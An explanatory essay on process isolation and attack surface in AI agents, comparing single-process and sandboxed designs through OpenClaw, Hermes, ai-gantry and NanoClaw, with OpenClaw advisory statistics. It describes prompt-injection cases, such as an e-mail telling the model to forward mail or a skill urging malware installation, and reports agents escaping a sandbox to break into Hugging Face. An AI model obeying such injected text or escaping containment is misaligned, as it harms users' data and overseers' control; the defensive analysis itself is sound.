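# Process isolation and attack surface in AI agents with access to user data

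## Processes, sandboxes and the argument for each design

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software for tasks such as searching a mailbox, saving files or running commands. People give agents access to their mail, documents and passwords because an agent can do little without them, but this access also makes the agent worth attacking.

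A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send it input. For an agent, these include every incoming message, every web page it opens and every network address where it accepts connections. The blast radius is everything an attacker can read or change after taking over one part of the system. Dividing an agent among several programs, instead of building it as one, can shrink the blast radius, but it often enlarges the attack surface because the programs have to exchange messages and an outsider might reach the channels between them.

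### One request, three arrangements

Suppose a user types "summarise today's mail and file the invoices". The agent loop is the code between the user and the model. It sends context to the model, reads the reply and runs the tool the model calls. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace this cycle through a family of open-source agents. The loop first collects the request, the recent conversation, a description of each tool, and notes from long-term memory, which might record where this user keeps invoices. It sends these to the model, which may run on the same computer or on a company's servers. The model returns a tool call, here a request for today's messages. The loop runs the mail tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back. With, say, thirty e-mails now in its context, the model identifies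 the two with invoices attached and calls the file tool to save the invoices. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a summary or the loop reaches its step limit.

In a single-process design, the agent's loop, memory and tools all run in one process, which is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. The design has no internal network interface, and the loop calls the mail tool like any other function. The mail password, the text of the thirty messages and the code that opens PDF attachments are all in the same process memory, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the PDF code also gets the password.

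The developer can instead make each tool a separate process. The loop starts the mail tool and the file tool as child programs and communicates with each through a pipe, a private channel that the operating system sets up between parent and child. The mail password can stay in the mail tool. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the PDF code then gains control of a process that never held the password in its memory.

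In the third arrangement, the loop connects to its tools over a network. Each tool listens on a port, a numbered address at which a program accepts connections. One tool can then serve several agents or run on another machine, but it has to identify who is connecting. Many developers consider it enough protection to use a loopback port, a network address intended only for programs on the same machine. This blocks connections from the internet, but not from other programs the user has installed. *zeph*'s developers, whose agent can open a port for code editors, warn that if the user sets no secret token, any process on the same host can give the agent commands.

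### What the operating system separates

Operating systems protect memory by process but files mostly by user account. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes the rule for Unix systems, which broadly include Linux and macOS. A process cannot control an unrelated process, but the system grants file access according to the user's identity and groups. Two processes started by the same person can therefore usually read the same files. In the example above, the PDF code never held the mail password in memory, but if the mail tool also saves the password to a file in the user's home folder, the PDF code can open that file.

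Even memory isolation is weaker when processes share a user account, because Unix debugging facilities can let one process inspect another owned by the same user. Provos and colleagues prevented this by running their untrusted process under its own account, but they could not stop it from connecting to other services on the same machine. Blocking those connections requires another mechanism, and keeping data from leaving the machine requires egress control, which limits where a program may send data.

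*Secure Hermes on a Work Machine*, Nous Research's guide to its open-source Hermes Agent, describes a list of files that the agent's file tools cannot write to. The list does not restrict the terminal tool, which runs under the same user account, and Nous Research tells users to treat the list as a guard against accidents.

No arrangement of processes prevents prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a message, file or web page as if its user had written it. Suppose one of the thirty e-mails contains an instruction for the model to forward the other twenty-nine to a stranger. If the model follows it, the model outputs a call to the mail tool, the loop starts the tool, and the tool sends the e-mails. Each part stays in its own process and within its permissions, because the malicious instruction takes the same route as a legitimate one.

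Pirch and colleagues compare the model's context to memory that every program shares. They found no deliberate attempt to divide it in the four agents they studied, so one tool's output is still in the context when the model decides how to call the next. They propose giving each tool call its own context. This is called context isolation, and the research prototypes IsolateGPT and ACE implement it. They do not consider filters that try to recognise malicious text a firm boundary. *Agentic AI and Security* reports the harsher view of the security specialist Bruce Schneier that no agentic system is secure against these attacks.

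### The boundaries in order of strength

A function call is the weakest boundary and offers almost no protection against hostile code, since code inside a process can usually read and alter whatever else the process holds. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* therefore names the operating system as the only security boundary against a hostile model. Hermes asks the user before it runs dangerous commands, scans new extensions and hides passwords in its output, but the policy doesn't count these measures as containment, because they all run inside the agent and check text that an attacker may have influenced.

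The next design is a separate process, which has the limits just described. A sandbox adds restrictions, enforced from outside the program, on the files, network and devices the program can reach. A container is a sandbox that has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, which explains how that open-source agent can separate its parts, describes a fairly strict default container that has no network access, cannot change its system files and runs without administrator rights. A flaw in the shared kernel could still let a program escape the container.

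A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, ranks containers below microVMs, which are small virtual machines with a stripped-down kernel. A hostile program in a microVM has direct access only to that kernel, and must break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Prasakis has an interest in ranking microVMs higher because he built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents, though large cloud companies also run strangers' code in microVMs. He declines to place Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, on the same scale. Programs in Seatbelt share the host's kernel, but that kernel enforces the sandbox's rules, and the comparison depends on the attacker.

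A separate machine is the strongest of the six because it shares only a network connection with the rest of the system. OpenClaw can run coding work on a temporary cloud machine. That machine's credentials expire after ten minutes, and it may request only a short list of operations from the main program.

A virtual machine that contains the user's whole home folder and has an open internet connection protects the rest of the computer but not the home folder. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the host, which keeps malware off the machine, from the boundary between the sandbox and the network, which keeps data from leaving. For an agent that reads mail, the network boundary matters at least as much. Either boundary can fail. Prasakis cites OpenAI's agents, which exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox, reach the internet and break into Hugging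 Face, a platform for sharing models.

Protection also depends on which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox. Hermes users can run only the agent's shell and file commands in a container, which leaves its plugins and several helper programs on the host. Or they can sandbox the whole agent, which puts every part under the same limits but doesn't protect the parts from each other. Nous Research recommends sandboxing the whole agent if it reads the open web or incoming mail. Many users of coding agents seem to use no sandbox at all. Prasakis surveyed 68 of them, and fewer than 40 per cent ran their agents in one. He recruited them from his professional network, a start-up community and his university, and he calls the result anecdotal.

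### The case for one process

Every channel inside an agent needs a message format, code to parse it, a check on who is calling and a rule for what happens when the other side misbehaves. Someone must write and review the code for all of this, and any of it may be wrong. An agent without internal channels has no internal messages to authenticate and no port for an attacker to find. Its owner can take a minute to list the machine's open ports and check that the agent has none.

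*ai-gantry* (2026) is a free personal agent whose developer defends this position in the documentation. The developer describes its process model as "One OS process" and promises that the program will never open a port. The agent reaches its user through Telegram, Discord or Slack by making outbound connections to check for new messages, and it will not start without a list of permitted senders. The developer rules out WhatsApp's business interface because it would need an inbound port. For health checks, the agent writes a row to a local database file and a second command reads it, which also avoids opening a port. Running a second assistant requires a second copy of the program.

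The agent's loop, chat connection and memory share a process, but despite the slogan, the tools for mail, calendars or fitness data are separate programs. The agent starts them as child processes and communicates with them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The developer lists sandboxing among the things the project will not do, and leaves it to the host or to a container around the whole agent. If the agent and its tools run under the same account, a compromised tool could therefore probably read the agent's memory database.

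*ai-gantry* mainly demonstrates the value of having no inbound port, which an agent can achieve with any number of processes. Bike4Mind, a company that develops a competing agent, commits to no listening ports by default in its *OpenClaw Security Analysis → B4M CLI Design Principles*. It also commits to running the model's reasoning and tool execution in separate processes, connected by local channels that have no network address. These are a vendor's intentions, not test results, but nothing in them is technically unusual. The argument about ports counts against tools reached over a network, but only the argument about the amount of code counts against child processes on private pipes.

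### The case for several

The argument for dividing an agent into isolated parts is that it limits the damage a flaw can do. A flaw in the PDF code exposes only what that code can reach, and the developer can keep that to very little. OpenClaw uses this argument against agents that keep the agent loop, chat connections, credentials and shell under one user account. A virtual machine around such an agent separates it from the host but leaves the shell next to the credentials. The point is correct, though OpenClaw makes it on a page that compares its product favourably with Hermes. OpenClaw also acknowledges there that its own sandboxing is off by default and that its plugins run inside the main process, so a standard installation has much of the same weakness.

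Older software offers evidence from people who were not promoting an AI agent. OpenSSH is a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Its server once ran as the superuser, an account with unrestricted rights, for as long as a connection lasted, so a single programming error could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Provos and colleagues split the server into two processes. An unprivileged child process handles all network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account and can see only an empty folder. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to its parent process, the monitor.

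The monitor accepts only a few types of request, and these change as the login progresses. At the start, the child can request the key exchange parameters and a signature. Later it can only check whether a user name is valid, and then whether a password is correct. The monitor shuts down if it receives an invalid request. The child can never request the signing key itself, so an attacker who takes over the child cannot steal the key.

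Separating privileges in OpenSSH changed about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and added some 3,000 new ones. Afterwards, about two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without special rights, and logins took no measurably longer. Provos and colleagues then examined five serious flaws, some of them unknown when they wrote the separation, and found that it would have prevented attackers from gaining superuser rights through any of them. One flaw was in an outside compression library, so a review of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. They also acknowledged, as defenders of a single process argue, that the interface to the monitor is itself a target and needs careful review. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory.

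### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, calls the principle of least privilege, by which each program gets only the rights it needs, "fundamentally wrong". Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail in the 1990s and from 1997 offered a cash prize for a security hole in it. Nobody had won after ten years, which he credits to qmail having few bugs and little code. He had also divided qmail among several processes and user accounts, and had once advertised this, but by 2007 he judged that limiting privileges in this way had not helped at all.

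His reason depends on the idea of trusted code, which is code that must be correct for the security rules to hold. An attacker who took over the part of qmail that sends mail could steal and corrupt all outgoing messages, however few other rights that part had, so it remained trusted code even after the division. In another of his examples, researchers had blocked a browser's address-lookup helper from accessing the disk. A bug in the helper still let an attacker redirect the user's web connections, so somebody had to fix it anyway.

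Bernstein still credits qmail's separate processes with making the flow of data easier to follow, which reduced mistakes. His preferred remedy is a very strict sandbox around a separate process. He describes an image converter that can only read one picture and write one bitmap. The converter is no longer trusted code, because an attacker who takes it over controls only the bitmap, which whoever supplied the picture already controlled.

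The two positions differ more about which code to count than about processes. Provos and colleagues counted code that runs with superuser rights, while Bernstein counted code that can harm any user's data. Bernstein's count fits agents better. Once someone has logged in, the OpenSSH child holds all of that user's rights, which is harmless because its input comes from that same user. An agent that opens an e-mail also works with its owner's rights, but its input comes from whoever sent the e-mail. Bernstein noted that an operating system does nothing to prevent one message in a mail reader from being used to steal the others. His strict sandbox can hold a converter for a single invoice, but not a model with thirty e-mails in its context, because the model has already mixed thirty sources.

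Bernstein's dismissal of least privilege goes too far. In *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a programmer answers that an attacker who crashes a shop's website does less harm than one who steals customers' card details, even if the same bug needs fixing in both cases. The reviewer in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2018), a commentary with the same title as Bernstein's paper, accepts his argument about trusted code and doubts only his claim that least privilege brings no progress. Pirch and colleagues offer a workable rule for agents: moving functions out of the core helps only if the parts outside have fewer rights and something checks their interactions with the core.

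### An invented example

A small calculation shows when each design wins. For every entry point, multiply the chance that an attacker gets in by the value of the data within reach from there, and add up the products:

expected loss = Σ (chance of compromise × data reachable)

The numbers below are invented. A user's data are worth 100 points: 40 for the mail, 10 for the invoice folder and 50 for everything else, including passwords. In the divided design, each tool has its own sandbox, and the parts exchange data through pipes.

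| Entry point | Chance per year | Data reachable in one process | Data reachable in sandboxed processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail tool | 2% | 100 | 40 |
| PDF converter | 3% | 100 | 10 |
| Agent loop | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Channel between the parts | 0.5% | no such channel | 100 |
| **Expected loss** | | **6.0 points** | **2.6 points** |

The divided design has the lower expected loss here, as long as the chance of an attack through the channel stays below 3.9 per cent. If a loopback port that requires no password replaces the pipes, and we assume the chance is 6 per cent, the expected loss rises to 8.1 points and a single process is safer. A single process is also safer if the developer divides the agent but leaves out the sandboxes. Every tool can then read all the user's files, so the expected loss is 6.5 points, which is the single process's 6.0 plus 0.5 for the channel.

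Bernstein's advice affects the second column. If a developer writes so little code, and so carefully, that the first three chances fall to a third of their values, the single process falls to 2.0 points and beats the divided design in the table. The same care would lower the divided design to 1.2. But the channel would also have to be better, because division would stop helping at 1.3 per cent instead of 3.9.

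The probabilities are the uncertain part of any such sum. Provos and colleagues made a cruder estimate of the same kind by assuming that errors are spread evenly over the lines of a program, so that two thirds of future errors would fall in the unprivileged part. The sum also counts data twice if two attacks succeed in one year, but this hardly matters while the probabilities are small.

Prompt injection must be counted separately. If the model has a 10 per cent chance each year of obeying a malicious e-mail, and its tools let it reach the mail and the invoice folder (50 points) in both designs, the expected annual loss rises by 5 points in each, to 11.0 and 7.6. Dividing the agent into sandboxed processes still saves 3.4 points, but that is now 31 per cent of the loss instead of 57 per cent. A mail tool that sends only to the user's own contacts might halve the added risk, saving 2.5 points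 in either design, about three quarters of what the sandboxed processes save.

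## OpenClaw: a gateway on a local port with plugins in the same process

OpenClaw has hundreds of public security advisories, so the case for each design can be checked against real flaws. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released this open-source personal agent in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it twice in January 2026. People install it on their own laptop or server and talk to it through chat apps. By late April it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *ASTELD*, a classification of AI agents by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026).

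### The gateway and what connects to it

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per machine, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The gateway also listens on a loopback port for WebSocket connections, which stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The Mac app, the command-line program and a web page called the Control UI control the agent through this port. Phones and computers can also connect to it as nodes, which let the agent use their camera, screen, location or command line.

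*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces a message through the code. If a user sends the request about mail and invoices over Telegram, the Telegram adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people, identifies the conversation the message belongs to and adds the message to the gateway's queue. The agent runtime, which contains the agent loop, then builds the context, including memory files and installed skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task.

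The runtime fetches files and web pages for the model within its own process. It passes shell commands to the gateway, which sends them over a WebSocket connection to a separate host-execution program. That program checks whether each command is on a list of permitted commands and whether the user has approved it, then runs it in a container or directly on the machine, depending on the settings.

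Plugins extend the gateway, for example with another chat platform or model provider. They are ordinary code that the gateway loads into its own process, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells users to treat them as trusted code. Because the gateway also holds the credentials for the user's chat accounts, a hostile plugin could probably read them from memory, even if the user has sandboxed shell commands.

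### Two descriptions of one program

Li and colleagues call OpenClaw a "monolithic daemon", one large background program. justinhuangcode's *Gateway*, a programmer's guide to the code, likewise describes a single process that runs the server, the chat channels, the agent runtime and the memory. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) criticize it for combining untrusted content, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access in a single execution loop. But Suwansathit and colleagues call OpenClaw a distributed runtime whose main subsystems communicate over WebSockets.

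Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different parts of OpenClaw. The channels, agent loop, memory and plugins share the gateway's process, while the Control UI, the nodes and the host-execution program are outside it and connect through the port. Because it has this internal network interface, OpenClaw isn't strictly a single-process design. The separation provides little protection, though, because the credentials, the user's messages and third-party plugin code are all on the gateway's side.

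OpenClaw therefore shows weaknesses of both designs. A flaw in a plugin exposes about as much as it would in a single process, and the port gives outsiders a way in that a single process would not have.

### How a web page reached a loopback port

On 30 January 2026, OpenClaw's developers released a fix for a flaw, CVE-2026-25253. A user who visited one malicious web page could lose control of both the agent and the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. The company depthfirst, which sells code scanning, discovered the flaw and describes it in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). Its scanner flagged part of the problem, and Mav Levin, a researcher there, then found the rest.

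The Control UI accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, saved the address and connected immediately. Its first message included the user's access token, the secret that proves to the gateway that a caller has permission, so whoever wrote the link could have the token sent to an address of their choice.

If OpenClaw ran on a laptop, a stolen token alone might have done little harm, because an attacker on the internet cannot connect to a loopback port. The victim's browser can, because it runs on the same machine. Browsers normally restrict what a page from one website can do with another site, but they rely on the WebSocket server to check which site a connection came from. OpenClaw's server did not check, so a page from any site could reach the gateway through the visitor's browser.

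The last failure was that the token let its holder change the agent's safety settings through the same interface that started commands. An attacker could switch off the approval prompts and run commands on the host instead of in the container, without needing a flaw in the container. In *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (The Hacker News, 2026), Levin said the developers had designed these defences to contain a misbehaving model, for example after prompt injection. He said they don't limit the damage from a stolen token, although users might expect them to.

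With the fix that depthfirst describes, the Control UI now prompts the user before connecting to a new gateway address. This protects the token but does not by itself change what an attacker can do with a stolen one.

A browser runs code from every site its owner visits, and that code can reach the local port, so even gateways listening only on loopback were vulnerable, as Steinberger warned in his advisory. Using a pipe between two programs instead would have prevented this, because a web page cannot open a pipe. But the Control UI is itself a web page, so it needs a port. The agent *ai-gantry*, whose developer promises never to open a port, avoids the problem by having users do everything through a chat app.

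Within a month, researchers had found another way to attack the gateway through the same port. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how the gateway applied weaker checks to connections from its own machine. It neither limited nor logged wrong password guesses from loopback addresses, and it approved new devices from those addresses without asking the user. A web page could therefore guess a weak password at hundreds of attempts a second and register itself as a trusted device. The flaw was in OpenClaw's core and required no plugins. Gateways protected by a long random token instead of a password should have withstood the guessing. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within a day of the report. Oasis sells software for managing agents' access, so it has a product to promote.

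The port was also a route for prompt injection. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) reports that outsiders could write arbitrary text to the log of a gateway exposed to the internet. The agent reads its own log when it troubleshoots, so the model might have followed that text as an instruction. The developers fixed this in mid-February.

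Many gateways were open to the internet, although loopback is the default. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* puts the number at 135,000 in early 2026, while ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) gives about 245,000 for the spring. Neither figure shows how many an outsider could have entered. OpenClaw now listens beyond the local machine only if its owner has set up a working login.

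### What 470 advisories record

An advisory is a notice about a security flaw, usually with the affected versions and the fix. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The advisories came in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. The table shows what share of the flaws lay in each part of the system, and how those shares had changed since a count of 190 advisories in February.

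| Location | Advisories | Share | Share in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's WebSocket interface | 121 | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Model context | 11 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% | 0% |
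| Connection to the model provider | 2 | 0.4% | 0% |
| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| **Total** | **470** | **100%** | **100%** |

The gateway interface also had the most serious flaws, of which the study lists 7 as critical and 47 as high. Some were more dangerous in combination. For example, one of the model's tools accepted any gateway address, so a prompt injection could make the model send the gateway's token to an attacker. The attacker could then use the token to change the list of approved commands, and the host-execution program would run whatever the new list allowed. The developers restricted the tool to known addresses and blocked changes to the list by that route. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the way OpenClaw spread its security checks across its parts, with no single check covering the whole path from the model to the host.

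The channel flaws had little to do with processes. Of the 35 in the February count, 13 involved the list of permitted senders, which an agent needs whether it runs in one process or several. In Nextcloud Talk, for example, each user has a permanent identifier and a display name they can change. OpenClaw accepted a match on either one, so a stranger could get past the list by taking a permitted person's name. The developers removed the name check there and in Telegram, where the project's own tests had treated matching by username as a feature. Each platform's adapter had its own version of the sender check, and Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

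The command policy failed because it checked the text of a shell command, and the shell can interpret the same text differently than the policy does. Researchers kept finding such mismatches, and each fix handled one kind. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted programs without a shell, which would remove the second interpretation.

OpenClaw originally passed its settings to Docker, the software that runs its containers, without checking them. Anyone able to influence those settings could give a container access to Docker's controls, and through them to the host. The fix included a new 208-line module that rejects dangerous settings. A later flaw was in OpenShell, another sandbox that OpenClaw supports. ClawSpiral reports that the security company Cyera found a gap between when the software checked where a file would go and when it wrote the file. During that gap, an attacker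 could redirect the file outside the sandbox. The developers have fixed this flaw too.

Some attacks in the plugin and skill category never went through OpenClaw's command checks. One skill, advertised as a source of financial data, included instructions for users to first install a helper program, which was malware. OpenClaw gave the skill's text the same authority in the model's context as the owner's instructions, so the agent passed the advice on, and the user was expected to run the installer by hand. Running each plugin in its own process would not have helped. *ASTELD* cites an audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in OpenClaw's public marketplace. Later reports raised the total to 1,184.

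### How much would one process have saved?

Suppose the developers had built OpenClaw without the gateway port and without the link between agents. This would have removed the location of at most 122 of the 470 advisories:

(121 + 1) / 470 ≈ 26%

Another 39 advisories, or 8 per cent, are flaws in the isolation layer, which an agent without a sandbox would not have either. This is not an advantage of leaving out the sandbox, because an attacker would then already be on the host and would not need a container flaw to reach it. The remaining 309 advisories, about two thirds, concern parts that a single-process agent with the same features would still need.

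The 26 per cent may be too high, because some gateway flaws could also occur in an agent without a gateway. In April, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) describes as a bypass from the model to the operator. A model under prompt injection, with access to the gateway's settings tool, could change the sandbox rules, the plugins and the login requirements without any outside connection to the port. A single-process agent with a settings tool could have the same flaw. OSV published the flaw ten days after the study's period ended, so it is not among the 470, but some of the 121 gateway flaws are probably similar. If half of the 121 would also have occurred in a single process, the reduction would fall to about 13 per cent.

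The figure may also be too low, because the study counts some flaws in other network entry points under different headings. Ten of the 35 channel flaws in February involved webhooks, which are messages that a chat platform sends to an address on the user's server. OpenClaw accepted some of them without checking that they came from the platform. If webhooks account for the same proportion of the 119 channel flaws in the full count, they add about 34 advisories, and an agent with no inbound connections would have avoided roughly a third of the total. Including the flaws that let outsiders view the sandbox's screen or control its browser without logging in would raise the share further.

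The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look for flaws. It rose from 190 to 470 in about two months, and the software is unlikely to have become more than twice as dangerous in that time. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding bugs, advertises itself as the largest source of OpenClaw disclosures. Not every advisory describes a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), from March, only clarifies that plugins run in the gateway's process and count as trusted. OpenClaw says it received 109 reports marked critical, of which it closed 95 as invalid and published 14.

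The low count for the model context, 11, is the least reliable guide to risk because OpenClaw's developers do not accept prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. A malicious e-mail that makes the agent forward the user's mail with its permitted tools therefore produces no advisory, although this may be the most likely attack on an agent that reads mail.

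A single review by one team avoids some of these problems. The security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 flaws, rating 2 high and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own post. The review was part of a programme run by OpenAI, where Steinberger has worked since February. Some flaws arose because a permission did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next, and others because the software checked one resource and then acted on another. Both mistakes are possible however many processes the software uses.

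### One trusted operator

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* answers much of this criticism by limiting what the project promises. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can send messages to an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Anyone who can edit the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate user accounts or on separate machines.

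By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval prompts, which its developers call intentional. In February, however, depthfirst described prompts before dangerous commands as the default. Also by default, an agent outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those with other users. Sandboxing an agent limits what that agent can read but does not hide its conversations from unsandboxed agents. An owner who wants to keep the contexts of a family assistant and a work assistant separate has to configure that isolation or run two gateways.

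This position is coherent for one person on one laptop, because an operator who already has full control of the computer gains little from being kept out of parts of the agent. But the attackers in the January and February cases were outsiders using a web page, not rival users of a shared gateway. Because there was a single trust boundary, a caller who got past the login had the operator's authority over everything.

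The position is harder to defend for incoming mail. The developers advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act, and to limit the damage it can do on the assumption that the model can be manipulated. This advice is sound, but the list of permitted senders only controls who can message the agent directly. It doesn't block instructions in an e-mail that the agent opens at its owner's request. Limiting the damage from such an e-mail depends on sandboxes and tool restrictions, and the sandbox is off by default.

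### Isolation options since then

An owner who turns the sandbox on can run it in local Docker containers, on a remote machine over SSH, or with OpenShell, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. Support for Podman, an alternative to Docker, was added later. By default, each agent gets its own container, and the tools inside it work in a separate folder without access to the agent's usual one. An owner can also leave the main chat on the host and sandbox only other sessions, such as group chats. The developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". The gateway and any tool the owner exempts run outside the sandbox.

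OpenClaw can also move whole sessions to other machines. It offers temporary cloud machines for coding work, while the gateway calls the model and keeps the permanent transcript. The cloud machine holds no long-lived credentials for the model provider or GitHub, and it receives only a limited part of the conversation at each turn. OpenClaw offers a similar arrangement on a node the user owns. The node can run each session in its own container, and the setting that requires this is on the node, where a request from the gateway cannot change it. For those sessions, this fixes the weakness Levin pointed out in January, that a stolen token was enough to turn off the sandbox.

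The August 2026 release changed permissions more than processes. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, an owner can give each session read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. Each approval now covers the exact command and session it was given for, and if the command runs a script, the software checks that the script has not changed since the review. The release also added controls for pairing local devices and for failed logins over loopback, the two subjects of Oasis's report. Sessions from before the update keep their old permissions unless somebody changes them.

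ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that OpenClaw also stores protected credentials unencrypted in a local file and that a new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. As of late November, OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* still described native plugins as running in the gateway's process. The developers have put a good deal of work into loading, replacing and restarting plugins safely, but that work is for reliability, and a plugin can still reach whatever the gateway can.

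An owner can respond by putting the entire gateway in a container or another outer sandbox. NVIDIA, which promotes its own software for this, recommends doing so in *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox*. Its NemoClaw package makes most of the agent's files read-only, removes programming and network tools an attacker might use, and prevents the host's sensitive settings from reaching the agent. As with Hermes, a sandbox around the whole agent does not separate its parts, so the plugins still share a process with the chat credentials.

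## NanoClaw and a test of four agents

NanoClaw, an open-source alternative to OpenClaw, combines the single-process and divided designs. One small process on the host handles the chat connections, and each agent runs in a container. Gavriel Cohen, a software developer, wrote NanoClaw in early 2026 after using OpenClaw to manage sales at his marketing agency. He told Software Engineering Daily that he found a plain-text file in which OpenClaw had saved the messages from every WhatsApp group he belonged to, although he had added OpenClaw to only one.

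Cohen has a commercial interest in the design. His company, NanoCo, has raised $12 million. It maintains NanoClaw, which is free, and charges businesses to set up and run agents built on it. When VentureBeat covered the project, it disclosed that Cohen was vice president of a public relations firm that often works with companies it writes about.

### From the chat app to the container and back

NanoClaw's home page calls its architecture "Single process + isolated containers". The single process is the host program. The agent loop runs in the containers, so NanoClaw as a whole is not a single-process design.

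When the request about mail and invoices arrives over Telegram, the host checks the sender and works out which agent the chat belongs to. It writes the message to a database file, the agent's inbox, and starts a container if none is running. A short program in the container checks the inbox and passes new messages to the agent. By default, the agent is Anthropic's Agent SDK, a wrapper around the coding agent Claude Code. The agent fetches the mail and saves the invoices in a folder it shares with the host. The short program then writes the summary to a second file, the outbox, and the host sends it to Telegram.

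Only the host writes to the inbox, and only the container writes to the outbox. Cohen chose this arrangement because a single database with two writers produced conflicts and errors. It also lets messages cross the boundary without a port. Scheduled tasks and messages between agents take the same route, so the host can check each one before acting on it. The host shuts the container down after about half an hour without activity, and the next message starts a new one.

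### What a container can reach

A mount is a host folder made available inside a container. NanoClaw's *Security model* lists the standard mounts: a session folder, the agent's workspace and some shared program code. The agent can read the shared code and its own settings but cannot change either. The user's home folder, login keys and Docker's controls are not mounted.

An owner who wants the agent to work on other folders has to name them in an allowlist file. NanoClaw's *Hardening* explains that this file is outside the project's folder because agents can edit files in their workspace and could otherwise change the rules that restrict them. If the file does not exist, the host adds no extra folders. Some locations that usually hold keys and passwords remain blocked even if the owner lists them. Until April, by contrast, a manipulated model could rewrite OpenClaw's sandbox rules.

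Passwords and access tokens also stay outside the container, in OneCLI's Agent Vault, a gateway that adds them to the agent's outgoing web requests. The vault replaced NanoClaw's own proxy, which had held every secret in memory, as Cohen explained in *NanoClaw Adopts OneCLI Agent Vault* (2026). An attacker who exploited a flaw in the PDF code would find no mail password in the container, but could still use the mail account through the vault for as long as he controlled the container.

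The owner can set the vault to let the agent read mail freely but require approval before it sends or deletes any. If one of the thirty e-mails contained an instruction to forward the other twenty-nine and the model followed it, the owner would see an approval request and could refuse it. A manipulated agent could still upload the messages to a website, because containers have ordinary internet access by default. NanoClaw offers egress control that limits a container to the vault's gateway, but the developers keep it off by default because it breaks any tool that cannot work through the gateway.

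How far NanoClaw separates conversations depends on how the owner groups them. Agents in different groups have separate histories, files, memory and credentials. Within a group, each chat can have its own history and container, but all chats share one workspace and memory. NanoClaw's *Isolation levels* warns that a file the agent saves during one chat can appear in another, and advises owners to use separate groups for different people.

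Inside a container, nothing separates the tools from each other. The PDF code, the agent loop and the text of the thirty e-mails are all within the same limits. With the invented figures used earlier to compare the designs, and a container that holds only the mail and the invoice folder, the sum is:

expected loss = (2% + 3% + 1%) × 50 + 0.5% × 100 = 3.5 points

NanoClaw does better than a single process, which scores 6.0 points, but worse than an agent with a sandbox around each tool, which scores 2.6. It would lose its advantage over the single process if the chance of an attack through the channel between container and host rose above 3 per cent.

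### Three thousand lines against 400,000

*Don't trust AI agents* (Cohen, 2026) argues that developers should treat every agent as potentially malicious. Cohen considers confirmation prompts and lists of safe commands inadequate because they run inside the application, and a compromised agent can find ways around them. He also argues that agents should be isolated from each other, so that a personal assistant and a work assistant can't read each other's data. He wrote that all of OpenClaw's agents shared one container even with the sandbox on, but OpenClaw's current documentation describes one container per agent as the default, so that criticism is at least out of date.

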